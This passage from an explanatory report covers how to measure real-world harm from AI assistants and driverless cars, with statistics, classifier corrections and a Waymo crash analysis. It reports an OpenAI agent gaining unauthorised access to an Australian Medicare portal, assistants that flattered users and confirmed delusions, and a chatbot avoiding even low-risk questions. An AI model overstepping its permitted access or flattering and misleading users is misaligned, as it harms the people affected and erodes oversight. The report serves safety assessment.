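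The trial itself must not endanger people. An ethics board at Peking University approved the hospital experiment, and ARIA's plan required approval from NIST's research protections office before anyone enrolled. One safe way to test the medicine assistant is to give healthy people written descriptions of symptoms and ask what they would do, as the Oxford researchers did. But someone imagining chest pain is not frightened and feels no pressure from a job or a sick child to wait at home. Real patients behave more realistically, though the assistant could endanger them by falsely reassuring them.

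A maker could let real patients use the assistant while a nurse reads each conversation and phones anyone who seems at risk. The assessor would record what the patient decided before the nurse called. This would protect the patients and still let the assessor use their decisions as a surrogate for harm, but it would prevent many of the injuries needed to link wrong decisions to harm. The maker should explain the risk when asking participants for consent, and decide in advance how many dangerous decisions would stop the trial. If the trial goes well, the maker can release the assistant to a small share of the public first and compare those users with people who do not have it yet.

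## Measuring harm in use

After the medicine assistant's release, its maker can see people's real questions and the assistant's answers, but not most of the harm, because injuries happen later, at home or in hospital. Four kinds of record can help an assessor find that harm. The table lists them in order, starting with those furthest from realised harm, which is harm that has happened. Its example is a reader whom the assistant wrongly reassures and who sees a doctor too late.

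| Record | What it could contain about this reader | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation logs** | The reassuring answer | Whether the reader waited, and what happened next |
| **Surveys and follow-up** | The reader's own account of waiting and getting worse | Readers who do not reply, including those too ill to |
| **Complaints and incident reports** | An injury that somebody blamed on the assistant | Injuries that nobody connected with it |
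| **Hospital or insurance records linked to use** | The date, diagnosis and treatment | The reason the reader waited |

### Potential and actual harm in conversation logs

Logs are the largest of these records and the easiest to collect, but they are private, and nobody could read millions of them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often an assistant might give people false beliefs, or lead them to judgements and actions at odds with their own values.

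The researchers followed the method of Clio, a privacy-preserving tool that uses language models to read conversations. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on written scales from "none" to "severe" and described the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone. The researchers could study these summaries without reading the private conversations.

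The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", in which the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

These conversations could have harmed someone, but they include any in which the user ignored the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched separately for signs that a distortion had become "actualised", for instance that a user had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the assistant wrote. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%. Some of the users had ended relationships or lost money. The search for actual effects also covered conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing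 0.048% by the 0.076% rate for severe potential does not give the share of severe cases that became actualised.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds. People may act after the conversation ends and never return to mention it, and most of those who adopted a false belief still held it, so they saw nothing to regret. But these reasons apply only to cases the model missed, and false alarms would push the figures up. The 0.048% represents about 720 conversations, and the groups they analysed for moderate or severe reality distortion contain 7,200. If the model had wrongly labelled 1 in 10 of those as showing an actual effect, its errors alone would account for the whole figure.

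The published margin of error, from 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only chance variation in which conversations were sampled. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. This is reassuring about the scale as a whole, but a "severe" rating counts as agreeing with a "moderate" one, so the figure doesn't show how many of the severe ratings were false.

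The maker of the medicine assistant could not use the overall rate for its own product, because rates varied by subject. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations, and under 1% of these software conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 5% of conversations on health. Privacy rules also limited the researchers to examining one conversation at a time, so they could not detect small harms that accumulate across conversations.

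### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with more than 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Each of the two larger groups would be about 1.2 million.

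OpenAI says these are initial estimates that may change materially. The headline figures in its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, measured time spent on ChatGPT instead. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for over three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Time spent is easier to measure than distress, but even a short conversation can be dangerous.

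When an event is rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than true detections. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.05% of the medicine assistant's conversations contain a dangerous reassurance, and that the maker's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations it would give these results:

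| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous reassurance** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **No dangerous reassurance** | about 1,000 | about 998,500 | 999,500 |
| **Total** | about 1,450 | about 998,550 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.145% of conversations, nearly three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of its flags are correct. If $q$ is the flagged share, $\pi$ the true prevalence, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then

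$$q = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

because the flags consist of real cases that the classifier caught and other cases that it got wrong. Solving for the true prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-(1-Sp)}{Se+Sp-1} = \frac{0.0014495-0.001}{0.9+0.999-1} = 0.0005$$

which is the original 0.05%.

The correction works perfectly here because the example supplies the exact specificity. In practice the assessor has to estimate it, and small errors change the result a great deal. If the assessor estimated 99.95% instead of the true 99.9%, the same flags would give a prevalence of 0.106%, twice the true value. If the estimate were 99.8%, the calculated prevalence would be negative. Estimating a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 hand-labelled conversations.

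Having people check flagged conversations is much cheaper, and the assessor then doesn't need to know the specificity. If reviewers read a random 400 of the 1,450 and found that 31% were real, the assessor could multiply 1,450 by 0.31 to get about 450 real cases, then divide by the sensitivity of 90% to allow for the missed ones. This gives 500 again, with a range of about 430 to 570 because reviewers read only 400 conversations.

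The sensitivity remains hard to measure because the 50 missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations. Reviewers can concentrate on conversations that the classifier almost flagged. They can also plant test cases and check whether the classifier flags them. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, used this method to test the ChatGPT feature that is supposed to alert parents. Its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that no alerts arrived.

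According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after someone links the accounts, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced a notification. A dozen planted cases can reveal a serious weakness but are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Testers also may not write as distressed teenagers do.

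OpenAI's post doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity behind its estimates, so outsiders cannot correct them or tell whether OpenAI already has. If the 0.07% were an uncorrected share of flagged users, and the classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%, the true figure would be about 0.02%, or 180,000 people instead of 560,000. With the same sensitivity and perfect specificity, the true figure would be slightly higher than 0.07%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

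The measured rate also depends on whether it counts conversations or people, and over what period. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000, a person who has 100 conversations has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag, so heavy users would look more troubled even if they were not. The yearly share of people affected can't be worked out from a weekly figure alone. If the same 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%, but if they are different people each week, it is nearly 8%.

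False alarms also use up reviewers' time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. A company can reduce the load by flagging fewer conversations, but it will then miss more people in danger.

### Test results and real conversations compared

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, and then examined 20,000 of its real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team first gave Ash and six general-purpose models four published sets of test questions. On the set covering suicide, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time and the other models between 18% and 52%. Ash's rate on self-harm questions rose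 from 0.4% to 10% when testers added that the request was for a presentation.

The other sets were less informative. Every system scored close to 100% on two of them, so the scores could not show which system was better. The fourth measured how directly a system answers questions about suicide. Ash answered directly 11% of the time, and three GPT-5 models did so between 54% and 68% of the time. But Ash also avoided direct answers to nearly all the questions that clinicians considered very low risk, which the GPT-5 models always answered. Its low score could reflect caution or a general tendency not to answer directly.

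In the real conversations, the researchers checked whether people who mentioned suicide or self-harm received details of a crisis service. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 possible cases. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80. Ash had given crisis information in 77 of those 80, and the other 3 concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

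Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. But the 800 include many false alarms, which could not have been failures because the person was never in danger. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the rate is nearly 4%. If all 456 conversations that the safety classifier caught were also real cases, and Ash handled them properly, the rate is about 0.6%.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's verdicts. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis information in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.50%. That rate is per conversation, and most conversations give Ash no opportunity to fail. For people who needed help, the evidence is six successes out of six, so a failure rate as high as 39% remains plausible.

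The same 600 conversations can be used to correct the model's count. The model flagged all 6 real cases and 5 of the other 594, so its specificity was about 99.2%. Under the rule that at least three of the four readings had to agree, it flagged 482 of the full 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. The formula reduces this to 1.6%. But 594 conversations are too few to estimate the specificity very precisely. Its plausible range is 98.1% to 99.7%, which gives a corrected prevalence between 0.5% and 2.1%.

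The 6.2% from the test counts harmful content, while the 0.38% from the audit of real use counts missing crisis information, so the lower figure doesn't show that the test exaggerated the danger. The other six models weren't audited, so nobody knows whether Ash's advantage over them holds in use.

Real conversations did include a case missing from the test questions. One user referred to self-harm through a private code of symbols and colours, which the safety classifier failed to recognise when the user returned to it later. A person writing test questions would be unlikely to invent such a code. Companies can use real conversations to improve their tests. For an evaluation published in August 2026, the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis. It made the simulations more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic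 about how people use their chatbots. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly when the subject came up in role play or creative writing.

Neither kind of evidence shows what happened to the users. In one of Ash's three failures, the user left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation, so Ash apparently failed to meet its requirement without harm. Some users who did receive a crisis number may never have called it.

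### Asking users what happened

Surveys can measure what logs leave out, including how users feel and what they do between conversations. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes research in which most of the children said they used chatbots for help with homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. How they used chatbots was also associated with their mental health. This could mean that chatbots affect children's mental health, that unhappy children turn to chatbots, or both.

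Researchers can learn more by linking people's survey answers to their chat logs. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compares participants' conversations with their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of conversations for people who scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate depression, and 3.1% for the others. About 94% of the higher-scoring group's conversations were about something else, so a company that searched its logs for talk of mental health would see only a small part of how depressed people use its product.

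Joining the two also helps measure severity, which logs record poorly. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found no significant relationship between how distressed people were and how much personal information their conversations exposed. It also notes that equal exposure does not mean equal harm. If the medicine assistant's logs leaked, a user who had asked about an antipsychotic might lose a job, while one who had asked about hay fever would suffer little harm.

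The maker of the medicine assistant could send a short questionnaire a week after each question, asking whether the person saw a doctor, when, and whether anything went wrong. If it contacted 20,000 people, about 11 would have been injured, at the earlier rate of 5.5 injuries per 10,000 people. If 30% of people replied, the maker would expect to hear of about 3 injuries. If injured people were only half as likely to reply, because some were in hospital and others were angry with the maker, it would hear of 1 or 2 and would underestimate the injury rate by half. It should therefore telephone a random sample of those who did not reply. Even with these calls, a survey of 20,000 people would include too few injuries to measure the rate well.

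People can report what they did more reliably than why they did it. Someone who waited three days with an infection may blame the assistant afterwards, even though they would have waited anyway. Someone else may have forgotten the conversation. The questionnaire should ask about actions and dates first, and mention the assistant's answer only at the end.

### Complaints and incident reports

Some users write to the company unprompted. In March 2025, a month before OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, its chief executive and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, call the emails one of the first signs of trouble. They also describe a study of heavy users, published the same month, that suggested prompting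 people in very long sessions to take a break. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't return to the idea until months later.

The people who wrote those emails were delighted, so a system that counted only complaints would have recorded no problem. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The maker of the medicine assistant can expect few complaints from people the assistant wrongly reassured, at least until they become seriously ill.

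Public incident databases collect reports about many companies' systems. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts submissions from anyone and draws heavily on news stories. A maker can search such databases for hazards that its own analysis missed, because the reports can show that a kind of harm is possible. But they are a poor guide to how often a harm occurs, because they rarely include how many times each system was used. If one assistant has ten reported incidents in 2,000,000 answers and another has five in 100,000, the second has half as many reports but ten times the rate. Bengio and colleagues observe that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

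Reports also miss most harm when victims do not recognise its cause. Suppose that people report only 1 in 20 of the roughly 100 injuries the medicine assistant causes each year. If the regulator compared the 5 reports it receives with the tolerance of 10, it would wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe enough. Suppose the maker then halves the number of injuries, but a newspaper story raises the reporting rate to 1 in 5. The regulator now receives 10 reports, so the harm appears to have doubled. A count of reports can be corrected only if somebody estimates the reporting rate, for instance by sampling injuries from hospital records and checking how many were reported.

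Laws can raise the reporting rate by making reports compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must generally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread incidents or disruption of infrastructure.

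American states have passed narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws mainly address catastrophic dangers, so 100 late diagnoses a year from a medicine assistant would probably not have to be reported.

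### How long it takes for a report to arrive

In 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The breach shows how long an incident can remain unknown to the people it affects. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages released to parliament.

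| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |

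The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed patients' records or personal information. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained that the company had taken too long.

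A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. The EU's duty did not apply to the case, but if OpenAI had faced a similar 15-day limit from 12 August, it would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, because it starts only when the company becomes aware, and a company that never reviews its logs may never become aware. The email also waited almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, so the authority receiving reports needs a proper channel for them.

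Reporting delays distort injury counts even when every report eventually arrives. Suppose a quarter of reports about the medicine assistant reach the maker within a month of the injury. If the maker has received 2 reports about November's injuries by early December, it should expect about 8 in total. Recent months will therefore look safer than they were, which is especially misleading after an update, when the maker most wants to know whether injuries have risen. The maker can correct for this by recording the dates of each injury and its report, then using past delays to estimate how many reports have yet to arrive.

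Incident reports work better as one part of post-market monitoring, the continuous collection of evidence about a product in use. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for this and to gather data actively throughout the system's life. The medicine assistant's plan might combine a monthly check of randomly chosen answers, a check of flagged conversations, follow-up questionnaires and a telephone line for pharmacists and doctors. The plan should also state in advance what would make the maker act, so that the maker can't keep putting off action to wait for more reports. For example, the maker might stop the assistant from answering dose questions about children as soon as reviewers confirmed two excessive doses in a week.

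### Linking use to medical records

Hospital and insurance records are the most direct evidence of realised harm, because a clinician has examined the patient and recorded a diagnosis, but they rarely mention an AI system. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An official record of her death would not have included those conversations, so an investigator would need both the record and the chat logs. Even then, the investigator could not determine whether different answers from the chatbot would have saved her.

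For the medicine assistant, the maker would ask users for permission to match their questions with their health records. An independent body, such as a national statistics office, could do the matching and replace names with codes, so the maker never saw anyone's diagnosis and the hospital never saw anyone's questions. The assessor would choose beforehand which diagnoses to count and how soon after a question they must appear. Two days would miss infections that worsen slowly, while a year would include many injuries unrelated to the question.

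With complete records, the assessor would find about 1,100 injuries a year among the 2,000,000 people who asked a question. By the earlier figures, about 1,000 of those people would have been injured even without the assistant. The records would not identify the other 100, since a late diagnosis looks the same whether an assistant's reassurance or a busy week at work caused the delay. To find the added harm, the assessor would need to compare these people with people who did not use the assistant.

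Linked records also have gaps. People who refuse permission may differ from those who agree, and may have the most sensitive illnesses. Insurance data cover only treatment that somebody claimed for. A person who recovers painfully at home appears in neither record, though researchers might find them with a questionnaire.

All these methods start from users or from people who know that an AI system was involved, so they can easily miss harm to anyone else. If the assistant tells a man with a contagious infection to stay at home and he infects his mother, her hospital record has no link to his conversation. Some of the Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues sent confrontational messages to relatives and former partners. The logs contain the senders' regrets but not how the messages affected the recipients. The assessor could look for such harm by extending the matching to consenting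 members of a user's household, or by comparing infections in towns where many people use the assistant with infections in towns where few do.

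## Comparing harm with what would have happened otherwise

Linked hospital records would show about 1,100 injuries a year among the medicine assistant's 2,000,000 users, or 5.5 per 10,000, but they would not show that the assistant had added about 100 of them. To estimate how many it added, an assessor needs a baseline, which is the number of injuries expected without the assistant. The assessor also needs the exposure, in this case the number of users, because 1,100 injuries would be alarming among 20,000 users but unremarkable among 200 million.

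Companies often don't publish how much their systems were used. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, examined crashes of self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) counts 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise's cars and 10 for Zoox's. These counts don't show which company's cars were safer, because neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

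### Four ways to estimate a baseline

Randomised trials before release are usually too small to detect injuries this rare. After release, an assessor can choose among four designs, each using a different group to estimate what would have happened without the system.

| Design | Comparison | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched benchmark** | Similar people who do not use the system | The groups differ in ways that nobody recorded |
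| **Staged rollout** | People in areas that will get the system later | Some of them find a way to use it early |
| **Before and after, with a control group** | The same area earlier, adjusted for changes in an area without the system | The two areas would have changed differently anyway |
| **Withdrawal** | Would-be users while the system is switched off | The effects of earlier use persist |

For a matched benchmark, the assessor might compare each user of the medicine assistant with a non-user of the same age who has the same illness and lives in the same town. Suppose the non-users are still 10% more likely to suffer an injury than the users would have been without the assistant, perhaps because people with worse symptoms prefer to phone a doctor. The non-users' rate would then be 5.5 per 10,000, the same as the users' rate, and the comparison would not show the 100 added injuries.

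In a staged rollout, the maker opens the assistant to one region at a time and, each month, compares the regions that have it with those still waiting. The maker should choose the order at random, because otherwise it might start with the regions where it expects the best results. If a fifth of the people with questions in the waiting regions used the assistant through a relative's account, the comparison would show 80 added injuries a year instead of 100.

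A before-and-after comparison with a control group subtracts one change from another:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{with system}} - (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose that injuries rise from 5 to 6 per 10,000 in a region that gets the assistant in November, and from 5 to 5.5 in a region that does not. The calculation attributes half of the first region's rise to winter and half to the assistant. If flu would have hit the first region harder anyway, the calculation wrongly attributes that effect to the assistant, so the assessor should check whether injury rates in the two regions changed by similar amounts in earlier winters.

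Evidence is much weaker without a control group. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Drivers had illegally passed the stopped buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year, and the figure fell to a little over 7,000. The cameras probably deterred some drivers, but a comparison with a similar district without cameras would have shown how much of the fall had other causes.

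To use withdrawal, the maker could switch the assistant off in randomly chosen weeks, refer anyone who opened it to a pharmacist, and follow those people too. However, someone whom the assistant has taught to ignore a fever may go on ignoring fevers while it is off. This would make the weeks without the assistant more dangerous, so the comparison would make it look safer than it is. A maker that withdraws a system after an unusually bad month may instead overestimate its harm, because the next month would probably have been better anyway.

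None of these designs could verify the tolerance of 10 added injuries a year, because a rough baseline is enough only when the effect is large. Even if the assessor knew the baseline was exactly 1,000, chance would typically move the yearly count by about 32, the square root of 1,000. One year of records would give a good chance of detecting 100 added injuries, but detecting 10 a year would take about 78 years.

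### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The effect appears to be large for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside a matched benchmark for human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

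| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 182, or 841 fewer. In September 2026 Waymo said "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, but the 841 is a predicted number minus a counted one, and the prediction depends on how Waymo built the benchmark.

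Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and counting only passenger vehicles. The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and involves three further choices that change the result considerably.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. When a Waymo car hits another car, only the Waymo car's miles enter its record, so the fair comparison is with the crash rate of a single human driver. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

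The benchmark also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Location matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco fleet has 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but would have only 66% fewer if compared with drivers in Phoenix.

Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, the reduction would be 74%, and the estimate of 841 avoided crashes would fall by about 330. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities.

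The benchmark represents all human driving in the area, including driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The objection to that standard is that it is too low, as in the title of Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). A city deciding whether to admit the fleet may reasonably compare it with the traffic already on the streets. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, the right baseline is taxi drivers, but Waymo knows of no public data for that comparison.

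Two other explanations for the gap look weaker. Human-driven cars are older on average, but a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021, close to the 92% for human-driven cars of all ages. Waymo's cars also have no driver who could get hurt, and sometimes no passengers, which could lower the injury rate. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of airbag crashes was lower by the same 82%.

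### What the insurers' institute found

Waymo raised the human count to include unreported crashes, whereas IIHS reduced the driverless count to crashes that an ordinary person would have reported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 records that companies had filed with the federal government and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. That left 736 crashes.

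Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They thought so for 22% of them, or 159 crashes. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, 64 of them without a human driver, over about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the human figure as 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles. In crashes per million miles, the rates are

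$$\text{Waymo: } \frac{64}{50} = 1.28 \qquad\qquad \text{human drivers: } \frac{900{,}509}{222{,}000} = 4.06$$

which puts Waymo's rate 68% below the human one. Allowing for chance in a count of only 64, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 76%.

The result depends on judgements about which crashes people report. Teoh and colleagues considered between 17% and 19% of the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars reportable, which implies about 350 crashes in all. If they had counted every one, Waymo's rate would have been about 7 per million miles, much higher than the rate for human drivers. But they would have had to classify 203 crashes as reportable, instead of 64, for Waymo's rate to match the human one. They may have misjudged some crashes, but probably not that many.

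Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very uncertain because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, human drivers would have had about 2 crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the comparison by more than 40 percentage points. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury-crash rate 84% below its benchmark.

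The smaller gap in San Francisco is harder to explain, though Streetsblog USA suggests it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. This problem should affect injury crashes less, and for those the two methods give nearly the same result. IIHS found a reduction of 81% across the four cities. Both comparisons still rely on Waymo's own reports of its crashes and mileage. IIHS also warns that reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

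### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven when *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was published. The paper calculates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The reasoning is the same as for a clean test of the medicine assistant. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few even if nobody had died.

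One death would raise the number of miles required, and a small improvement takes far longer to prove. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet 20% safer than people would have to drive 11 billion miles to show it. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take about 50 years. But if Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 80%, roughly as much as they reduce injury crashes, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing that they are safer than people. At the same pace, they would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

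These distances are based on the national death rate, which includes freeways, and the rate on the streets where Waymo drives may differ. They also treat all the miles as driven by one system, although Waymo has changed its software many times. Simulation can provide evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But such a simulation tests the software only on the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have already had.

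### Driving past stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began to break this rule repeatedly. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. After a new release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it began to treat cars that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it. The feature for keeping clear of buses then overrode the requirement to stop, which protects children getting on and off, and the cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

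Waymo installed a correction in all of its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it told the Austin school district that the updates were in place. The district reported five more violations after that, though some of the cars involved may still have been waiting for the updates. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations cited 19 documented violations and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times, as the district wanted. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo refused to stop.

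On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24.

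*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes one of the later cases. On 12 January an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus in Austin, then asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Better software for recognising buses might have made the question unnecessary, but the November correction addressed a different fault. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

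In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the correction. This shows that the violations continued, but their rate could still have fallen sharply, because vehicles had been driving with the fault for only about two months before the correction and the period afterwards was much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential. It also quotes Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays.

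Austin's cameras provide part of a baseline because they record human drivers and Waymo's cars in the same way. At 7,000 violations a year, all drivers would commit about 3,500 in half a school year, and Waymo's cars committed 24 in that period. Waymo's cars were therefore worse than average if they made up less than about 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, and better if they made up more. Nobody has published that share. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but the filing does not give the rates.

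### A broken rule and a low injury rate

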